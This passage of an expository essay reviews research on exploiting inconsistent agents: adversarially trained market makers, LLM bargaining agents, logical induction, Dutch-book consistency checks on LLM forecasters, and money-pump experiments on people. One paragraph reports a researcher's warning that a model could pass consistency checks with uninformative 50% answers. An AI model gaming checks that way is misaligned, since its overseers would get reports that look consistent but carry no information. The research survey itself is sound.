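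| Market during training | Average profit | Standard deviation | Profit divided by deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random conditions, redrawn for each game | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary sets b | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Adversary sets A | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 |
| Adversary sets k | 66.9 | 12.7 | 5.27 |
| Adversary sets all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |

Training against the full adversary reduced the market maker's profit by about 3% and nearly halved the variation in that profit. The market maker had learned to keep its holdings small because the adversary could exploit large ones.

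The market maker learned nothing useful from an adversary that controlled only A. The adversary almost always chose the lowest rate, which reduced the market maker's profit, but losses improve an agent only if they depend on a fault it can correct, and these didn't. Without drift, the best offer in a single step is 1/k away from the price, whatever A is. The adversary that controlled only k also settled on one value, the highest, so the market maker was again training under unchanging conditions.

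Spooner and Savani also froze each trained player and trained the other against it, a test most researchers in this area have not run. Neither player changed its strategy, which suggests that the market maker was close to unexploitable within the game. But the adversary could not change the price's volatility or trade more than one unit at a time. A trader with other moves might still find a weakness, as local best response did in Full Cards, a poker program that had prepared for only two bet sizes. In other ways the adversary was unrealistically strong, because it could move the price for free and knew the market maker's holdings.

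Spooner and Savani got almost the same benefit from a much simpler method, training a market maker under ordinary conditions with a penalty for holding the asset. Its ratio of profit to deviation was 9.36. Its average profit was slightly lower, at 63.4, and it charged a wider spread. Designers who already know about a weakness may be able to remove it without training against an opponent.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and an adversary that they trained first and then froze. The ratio was 5.93 after training under ordinary conditions, 14.79 after training under random conditions and 16.54 after training against the full adversary. Most of the improvement in their experiment therefore came from varying the conditions, and only a little from the adversary. They then let the market maker decline to trade,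 much as Hájek's bettor can decline a bet. It still offered to buy and sell more than 95% of the time, and the ratio rose only to 16.64. Wang and colleagues suggest that each trade carried little risk because it involved a single unit.

According to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024), Gašperov and Kostanjčar built another successor in 2021, in which the adversary instead shifts the market maker's own offers away from their intended prices.

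### Teaching a language model to haggle

A negotiating agent has to reach deals as well as avoid bad ones. In 2023, Zun Li, Marc Lanctot and colleagues applied PSRO, which trains each new agent against a population of earlier ones, to bargaining games. They weighted the members of the population using a rule based on the *Nash bargaining solution*, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. In tests with 346 people, some of the agents achieved about the same combined payoff with a human partner as two people achieved together. This is a good sign of cooperation but little evidence about exploitability, because an agent can help produce a large combined payoff and give most of it away.

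Work on language models has mostly used a single opponent that doesn't learn. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy household products from an untrained copy of itself. The buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost, and they have six rounds to agree on a price. After a deal, the buyer's reward is

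(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

A buyer who gets the product at cost earns 1, and one who spends its whole budget or ends without a deal earns 0. If the seller's cost is above the budget, any deal loses the buyer money and earns a negative reward. Offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

In one test, the model, acting as the buyer, had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, it opened at $50, offered its entire budget on the next turn and earned nothing. After training, it opened at $10, went up to $25 and then $30, and said that it could go no higher. The seller accepted $30, for a reward of 26/32.76 = 0.79.

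Early in training, the buyer quickly lowered its opening offers until sellers began to walk away. It then raised them a little, and sellers made deals again. Later it lowered them again, but by then it could keep the seller talking, and about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

Liu and colleagues tested the finished buyer against the seller from training, against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and against sellers instructed to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer:

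| Seller | Reward before training | Reward after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.01 | 0.77 | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 | 61% | 75% |
| Begging | −0.02 | 0.70 | 59% | 77% |
| Insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 | 35% | 73% |
| Stubborn | −0.37 | 0.12 | 1% | 40% |

The buyer clearly learned something general, since it earned more than twice as much from the GPT-5.4 seller as GPT-5.4 did in the buyer's role. But the three hostile sellers followed a short instruction about tone, and nobody had trained them to find this buyer's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues did not report training a new seller against the finished buyer.

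Their results suggest that such a seller would find a weakness in the buyer. The two sides' shares of the gain from a deal add up to one, so the seller's average share is roughly the deal rate minus the buyer's reward. This is 0.15 for the seller used in training, 0.28 for the stubborn one and 0.34 for GPT-5.4. A seller can nearly double its earnings from this buyer just by being told not to give in, even though it loses more than half of the deals.

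The cologne example shows why. The buyer bluffed that $30 was its best offer when it had $26 more to spend. The seller it trained against didn't learn from one negotiation to the next, so it never discovered that the buyer's final offers weren't final. Similarly, a poker player who trains against someone who always folds learns to bluff with every hand.

### Why a fixed partner may not correct an agent's faults

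Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained agents with 8 and 14 billion parameters as both buyers and sellers against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fixed the opponent to keep the task from changing during training and to prevent two learners from drifting together into degenerate play. However, an agent trained this way corrects only the faults that this opponent exploits.

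Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models of 2025. In some, the seller's cost was above the buyer's limit, so any deal would lose money for at least one side. OpenAI's o3, playing the buyer, got sellers to accept a loss in 5% of these cases, while no other buyer, including GPT-4.1, did so in more than 0.4%. Against o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%, but o3 never did so against itself. o3 had not been trained to exploit these sellers, but it bargained harder than the other buyers and exposed a weakness that they rarely revealed.

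Even a harsher opponent might not have helped, because of how the training counted losses. The agents first learned to imitate negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. They then trained against GPT-4.1 for a reward with three parts:

- up to 1 point for issuing commands in the correct format;
- up to 0.5 for consistency, which an agent loses by accepting a worse deal than one it has already rejected, or by proposing worse terms than the opponent has already rejected;
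- up to 1 for the agent's share of the gain from a deal.

The rule against accepting worse deals resembles Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps. The designers rewarded consistency directly instead of relying on an opponent to punish inconsistency. But they did not penalize losses, so a seller with a cost of $50 who accepts $45 earns zero for its share, the same as if it had walked away.

| Result | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
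|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the gain, against GPT-4.1 | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| 8B buyer's share, against o3-mini | 11% | 36% | 12% |
| 14B seller's deals when a good deal was possible, against GPT-4.1 | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| 8B seller's losing deals when no good deal was possible, against GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 8B seller's losing deals, against o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation made the agents more demanding, even against o3-mini, which they had not faced in training. Reinforcement learning then undid most of the change. The agents could earn something only by closing a deal, so they went back to closing deals, including bad ones. The larger seller almost never accepted a loss at any stage, so the problem may be limited to weaker models.

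The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues was penalized for breaking its limit, and the share of negotiations in which it offered more than its budget fell from 10% to 0.1%. Its opponent was no more hostile than GPT-4.1. Correcting this kind of fault seems to depend less on training against an exploiter than on using a reward that includes the loss. Bergemann and colleagues recommend adding such a penalty and training against several opponents. They report tests against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, but none against an opponent trained to beat the finished agents.

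### How toughness destroys good deals

A negotiator who refuses every offer can't be cheated and loses nothing, unlike a poker player who folds every hand, but the negotiator also gains nothing. Training an agent only to avoid bad deals would push it toward refusing every offer.

The 14-billion-parameter seller moved in that direction after imitation. Before training, it closed 97% of the possible deals and took 39% of the gain in them, so it earned about 38% of what was available. Afterward it drove harder bargains but closed only 49% of the possible deals. Even if it had taken 68% of the gain in those deals, the highest share any imitation-trained seller took in any price range, it would have earned only about 34% of the total. It therefore probably earned less than before training.

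Private information makes this difficult to avoid. Suppose a buyer with a budget of $56 never pays more than $30 for the cologne. This works well if the seller's cost is $23, but if the cost is $35, the buyer gives up a deal worth $21 to the two sides combined. The buyer can't easily tell these sellers apart, since a seller with a cost of $23 has an incentive to claim that it is $35. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both sides can keep their limits secret and walk away, and no outsider adds money, some worthwhile deals will be lost under any set of trading rules.

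However, a demanding opening doesn't have to lose many deals. As a seller, o3 opened at three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any of them, and it took 77% of the gain while closing 96% of the possible deals. A buyer that concedes quickly doesn't necessarily close more deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among the buyers, but it got the smallest share of the gain, 24%, and closed the fewest possible deals, 86%.

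### Poor bargains and losing trades

The cologne buyer who paid $56 got a poor bargain but broke even by its own valuation. A seller who accepts less than its cost ends up worse off than if it had not traded. Untrained language models make both kinds of mistake.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied poor bargains. Two copies of a language model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, color and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the importance of each term. The researchers scored each agent's outcome from 0, where it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

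Telling the seller what the buyer cared about didn't help the seller. Its average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, a drop small enough to be chance, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller's written reasoning showed that it usually understood the buyer's priorities, but it used this knowledge to please the buyer and rarely asked for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different models or interiors, the final price when the seller gave way was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer did.

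Opening offers mattered much more. In 123 sales of sedans, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues didn't test whether someone could exploit this by opening with an extreme figure. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to do that, with a first offer of $10.

Agents didn't reach more efficient contracts when each had to name, before every offer, something it would give up and something it wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, this requirement raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%.

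Other experiments found agents accepting outcomes that were bad by their own standards. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Davidson and others in which language models often accepted *dominated* offers, meaning offers that are worse than another option open to them. In Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five agents voted on joint projects, and each had a private minimum score below which it should have refused. One of the five secretly wanted the talks to fail. The table shows how often the groups agreed and how often they reached an invalid agreement, in which an agent accepted less than its own minimum:

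| Model | Agreements | Invalid agreements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |

The saboteur wanted no agreement, so it gained nothing from the invalid agreements. The agents made these mistakes without anyone exploiting them, and they made far fewer when they reasoned before acting. They improved by checking their own decisions, as Omohundro expected of self-improving systems, rather than because of pressure from an opponent.

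Some departures from ideal play cost an agent so little money that playing against an opponent would hardly correct them. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays a price set by the other bids, so bidding one's true value is always the best choice. One model did this in all 30 trials, while another did it in only one trial, though its bids were usually close to the true value. If a bidder offers $48 for an item worth $50 to them, the error matters only when the best rival bid is between those two figures, and then it costs at most $2. In these trials, such errors never changed who got the item.

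A high rate of agreement is a poor measure of how well an agent trades. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), language models representing six countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares, and a simulation then carries out the deals. A standard model reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57 out of 100 on an index of economic health, because some deals exceeded what the exporter could supply or damaged other parts of the economy. An agent that revised its approach after seeing the results of earlier deals scored 69. Kong and colleagues note that recent simulated markets for AI agents, such as Magentic Marketplace and AgenticPay, mainly measure completed transactions, profit and total welfare. None of these metrics measures exploitability.

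### Could someone pump these agents for money?

Suppose an agent values a lamp at $50. If it never sells the lamp for less than $50 and never buys it for more, no money pump involving the lamp will work on it, however badly it bargains. A trader might buy the lamp and sell it back at exactly $50 every time, but the agent would never end up behind. If an extreme opening offer can push the agent past its limit, it might sell for $45 and buy back for $55, leaving it with the same lamp and $10 less.

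Keeping to a limit therefore protects an agent from this kind of pump, but the agent also needs bargaining skill to get a good share of the gains. The sales at a loss to o3 and the invalid agreements among the five voters show that some models don't reliably keep to their limits. However, no one in these experiments tried to turn such lapses into a cycle. In the price negotiations, each agent was either the buyer or the seller of an item, and the negotiation ended with the first deal.

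Market makers repeatedly buy and sell the same asset. A trader can't profit by selling to Spooner and Savani's agent and immediately buying back, because the agent's buying price is always below its selling price. The researchers built the agent so that its spread could never be negative; it didn't learn this from the adversary. The adversary could profit only from price changes between trades.

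## What happens when someone bets directly against inconsistent judgments?

In the negotiation experiments, no one tried to turn an agent's lapses into a money pump. Other researchers have bet directly against inconsistent judgments, or calculated how much a bettor could win that way. Their targets include an idealized mathematical reasoner, language models that make forecasts, and people who choose between lotteries. These cases are closer to a Dutch book than any game is, because the bettor profits from a conflict between two judgments and doesn't need the other side to make a bad move. In this section, *coherent* probabilities are ones that allow no Dutch book.

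### Logical induction

Dutch book arguments normally set a standard that no real reasoner can meet. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 100%, so a coherent reasoner would have to know the 87,653rd digit of π without calculating it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a weaker standard that a computer program can meet.

The program sets prices between $0 and $1 for mathematical sentences and revises them every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate, slow process proves theorems and adds them to a list. Traders, which are also programs, buy and sell shares at each day's prices. A trader's computing time can grow from day to day, but no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

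A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible losses stay limited while its possible winnings grow without limit. Suppose the program keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked less than $10 by then, and it gains a certain 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that no one will ever prove or disprove. If a theorem establishes that at least one of two sentences is true, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 50 cents and hold shares worth at least $1.

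Under the *logical induction criterion*, no trader of this kind can exploit the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion by constructing one, in four steps:

1. For a single trader, the program finds prices at which the trader can't gain. Suppose the trader buys 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at price p, and sells when that number is negative. At 60 cents it doesn't trade. If another trader buys at every price, the program charges $1, and a share is never worth more than that. A theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the trader's sentences at once. The program finds a close approximation to them, which lets the trader gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, or less than $1 in total.
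2. The program makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they might lose more than the budget.
3. It adds the copies together into one large trader. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars trades at 1/2^(k+b) of its normal size. Trader k joins on day k, so the program has finitely many traders to consider each day.
4. Every day, the program works out how the large trader would respond to any prices, then sets prices from which it can't gain, as in the first step.

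The large trader therefore gains less than $1. Its losing copies can lose at most $2 altogether, because their budgets shrink along with their trades, so no single copy can have added more than $3. This means that the copy of trader k with budget b wins at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before its trades are scaled down. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, the limit is 3 × 2^15, or $98,304, however long it trades. Any trader whose losses stay limited has a copy with a large enough budget to trade freely, so its winnings are limited too.

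The first step works only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. The sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" shows why. It is true at any price below 50 cents, so buyers profit, and false at 50 cents or above, so sellers profit. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would be buying or selling at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such traders and prove that the prices of sentences like this one approach 50 cents over time.

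The program simulates these traders to work out what they would do before it sets the day's prices. This resembles the self-inspection that Omohundro expected of advanced AIs, with the simulated traders determining which faults the program checks for.

### Coherent in the limit, but not on any given day

The criterion forces the prices to become coherent in the limit, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, even though it doesn't mention those laws. Every price must settle down, because if one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could go on buying at 40 and selling at 60 forever. The price of every theorem approaches $1, and the price of every disprovable sentence approaches $0. If two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" approaches the sum of their separate prices. If it stayed five cents too low, a trader could buy the combined sentence, sell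 the two separate ones and gain five cents a day.

The program also learns patterns before proofs are available. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, even though each claim is either true or false.

On any given day, however, the prices are incoherent. The program gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences at a time. Shares in any other sentence and in its negation are both free, so someone who took one of each would be sure of $1. The criterion permits this because it rules out only unlimited profits. The program corrects such prices once its large trader starts to trade in those sentences.

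Nobody can compute in general how long a correction will take. Suppose that for any sentence we could compute a deadline by which its price must rise above 99 cents if it is a theorem, and similar deadlines for every price closer to $1. We could then test the sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price had missed a deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, so we would have a method for deciding which sentences have proofs, and logicians have shown that no such method exists.

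Garrabrant and colleagues call their program "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it uses its computing time poorly. Traders that need more computing time than the criterion allows can also exploit the program. The criterion covers only beliefs, so it puts no pressure on a reasoner's preferences.

### Arbitrage against forecasters

Researchers can calculate what a trader would win by betting against a language model's inconsistent forecasts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast logically related events in separate queries. They treated each forecast as a price and measured the profit available from *arbitrage*, which means trading on differences between prices that ought to agree. Two of the researchers had earlier run consistency checks on chess engines.

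The prices come from an imaginary market maker that changes them as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p earns ln(p/q) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) dollars if it doesn't. The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices of a set of related events.

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a party will win an election and, in another query, a 60% chance that it won't. The trader's best plan is to move the first price down to about 45% and the second to about 55%, so that they add up to 100%:

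| Trade | Party wins | Party doesn't win |
|---|---|---|
| "Wins", from 50% to 45% | −11 cents | +10 cents |
| "Doesn't win", from 60% to 55% | +12 cents | −9 cents |
| Total | +1 cent | +1 cent |

For an event and its negation, with forecasts a and b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b))

In the example, this is −2 × ln(0.447 + 0.548), or about 0.01. An ordinary bookmaker who sold the model both tickets at its stated prices would keep ten cents, but the profit here is smaller because the prices move against the trader. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057 because the metric gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

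Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the metric was at least 0.01. They applied ten rules to several models. The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, broke five of them:

| Rule | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 56% | 53% |
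| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 18% |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |
| The forecast for A equals the average of the forecasts for A with and without B, weighted by their probabilities | 47% | 45% |

More consistent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts. On the prediction-market questions, the correlation between forecasting error and violations of the rule about the chance of both events was 0.92. For some other rules, inconsistency had little or no relationship with accuracy.

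### Correcting forecasts with arbitrage

If consistent models forecast better, making a model consistent might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called *ArbitrageForecaster*. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, and gets the model's forecasts for both. It then treats the forecasts as prices, calculates how a trader would move them, and reports the new price for the original question. In the election example, it would answer 45% instead of 50%.

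One correction doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% for three wordings of the same question. ArbitrageForecaster might compare the first wording with the second and answer 55%, then compare the second with the third and answer 65%. So the researchers also applied the program to its own output, up to four times.

They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the underlying model and corrected its forecasts with three of the rules. Each repetition made the forecasts more consistent with whichever rule the program used. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for rewording and smallest for the weighted average. Correcting for negation and rewording together improved consistency with both. But the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. As with the repaired Go programs, the improvement covered the faults that the repair had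 targeted.

The election table helps to explain why accuracy didn't improve. The trader's profit equals the combined improvement in the two forecasts on a standard scoring rule, which is guaranteed but tiny. Each forecast's own score changes much more and can improve or worsen. The conflict between the forecasts shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. If the party wins, changing 50% to 45% makes the answer to the original question worse. ArbitrageForecaster reports only that answer, so its user doesn't get the guaranteed gain.

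Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could also learn to pass the checks with uninformative answers. For example, answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules for negation, rewording and the weighted average. They suggest training against an adversary that picks the checks it predicts the model will fail.

### Do the inconsistencies depend on how someone asks?

Checking ten rules can miss inconsistencies that a bettor would find by combining many forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) instead computes the most profitable Dutch book against a whole set of forecasts. It measures the guaranteed profit per dollar staked at fixed prices, which is zero only if the forecasts are coherent.

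Researchers asked 15 models about stock returns on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of ranges that were neither impossible nor certain, each in a separate query. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to the two combined. A bettor who buys the separate ranges, sells the combined one and puts a third of each dollar on each bet makes 1.1 cents per dollar.

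The average guaranteed profit over 100 combinations of stock and date ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones were usually more accurate. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less coherent on this test than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

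Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they asked GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions about how two stocks would move together more than doubled the guaranteed profit, raising it by about 0.24 cents per dollar. Irrelevant remarks also raised it, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increase came from a note in which the user admitted knowing nothing about forecasting and then guessed 70%. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning made the forecasts less coherent. Random variation was not the main cause, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

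However, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero when the researchers put all 14 questions in one query, so GPT-OSS-120B can evidently give coherent forecasts in that setting. But a bettor would have no reason to ask the questions together, and could instead ask each one in a new conversation, adding whatever remarks produced the most useful prices. A test with neutral wording may therefore understate what a determined exploiter could win.

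### Training forecasters

ArbitrageForecaster adjusts a model's answers without changing the model. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes training the model itself, using a bettor's guaranteed profit as a penalty. A program would generate related events, ask the model for their probabilities, compute the best Dutch book and push the model toward answers that reduce the bettor's profit. This could be done before anyone knew which events happened. The bettor is like the best responder in CFR-BR, since it always finds the most profitable bets against the current forecasts. However, it can bet only on the events in each batch, so the training might still leave conflicts between batches.

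Andrews stresses that coherence alone doesn't make a good forecaster. For example, a model that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. He therefore intends the penalty to supplement other training.

Training on real outcomes can also make forecasts more coherent, even if no one rewards coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles and used them to train a model with eight billion parameters. The model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Its reward combined accuracy with a score of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time gets its highest average score by reporting 70%.

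The training improved the model's accuracy and calibration, and its long-term forecasts became much more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark. Each wrong forecast lowered the model's reward separately, and nobody was betting against its inconsistencies. Because the true probabilities are coherent, moving forecasts closer to them tends to remove conflicts, but a small conflict between two forecasts can remain if each is close enough to the truth.

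### Money pumps on people

Economists have run actual money pumps on people by exploiting *preference reversals*. In a typical experiment, people choose between a safer bet, such as an 81% chance of £4, and a long shot, such as a 19% chance of £18. They also put a price on each. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite combination is much rarer.

Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but values it at £3 and the long shot at £5. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for £5, let them exchange it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for £3. They now have neither bet and are £2 poorer.

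*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews several experiments of this kind. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put people through losing cycles of trades whenever their choices and prices conflicted. When the tasks were repeated, people quickly learned to give answers that the experimenters couldn't exploit. They also avoided losses on new pairs of lotteries.

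In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren tested whether the lesson carried over to decisions that no one could exploit. After the money pump, people made hypothetical choices between lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. These choices also became more consistent, mainly because people put lower prices on the long shots. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found that just explaining money pumps with made-up examples had similar effects.

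This lesson spread further than ArbitrageForecaster's corrections did, but it isn't clear what people had learned. Loomes and colleagues point out that consumers rarely meet such an obvious money pump outside a confidence trick. They think people probably avoid such tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by forming consistent preferences. The subjects in the laboratory may have done something similar. Someone who loses money after pricing a long shot too high can stop the losses by putting a low price on every long shot. In the 2007 experiment, people lowered their prices for unlikely prizes even outside the preference-reversal tasks.

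However, lower prices may also have been the right correction. People usually choose cautiously between lotteries, and a cautious person shouldn't value a long shot at more than its average payout. Loomes and colleagues note that people often price long shots above that average when asked for a price. Any process that removed preference reversals would probably have to lower these prices, so the drop fits both explanations.

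### Do ordinary markets have the same effect?

Loomes and colleagues tested whether preference reversals would disappear in a market where nobody ran a money pump. Their 175 subjects traded the two lotteries described above in groups of five or seven. Each lottery had separate auctions for buying and selling, and each auction ran for six rounds. The middle bid or offer set the price. At the end, each subject chose once between the two lotteries.

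| Prices from | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

The average selling price of the long shot fell from £5.39 to £4.14 but stayed above the average payout of £3.42. The usual kind of reversal became slightly less common among sellers, while the opposite kind nearly doubled. The total number of reversals didn't fall for either buyers or sellers.

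The auctions did reduce another inconsistency, people's tendency to demand more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. For the long shot, the average gap between the two prices fell from £1.46 in the first round to £0.53 in the last. Among the traders whose bids and offers set the market price, it fell from £1.65 to £0.20, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

An auction can correct this second fault because the fault sometimes costs the seller money. Suppose a seller who values a lottery at £3.50 demands £5, and the market price turns out to be £4. The seller misses a gain of 50 pence and has a reason to ask for less next time. If the price had been £3, the same mistake would have cost nothing. A preference reversal, by contrast, is a conflict between a price and a choice. The auctions gave people no feedback on their choices, so this conflict never cost them money. Professional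 traders exploit price differences in real markets, but Loomes and colleagues observe that ordinary consumers feel the effects only indirectly.

By contrast, James Cox and David Grether had reported in 1996 that reversals became somewhat less common over repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect that people in that experiment were partly copying earlier market prices. The second-lowest offer set the price in those auctions, so copying it would have lowered most sellers' prices, especially for long shots. To avoid this bias, Loomes and colleagues used the middle offer to set the price in their own auctions.

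One weakness of their design is that people practiced setting prices many times but made the choice only once. More practice at choosing might have brought their choices into line with their prices. Loomes and colleagues think this unlikely, because in other experiments people became more cautious as they made more choices between lotteries. More people would then have chosen the safer bet, and any who still priced the long shot higher would have added to the reversals.
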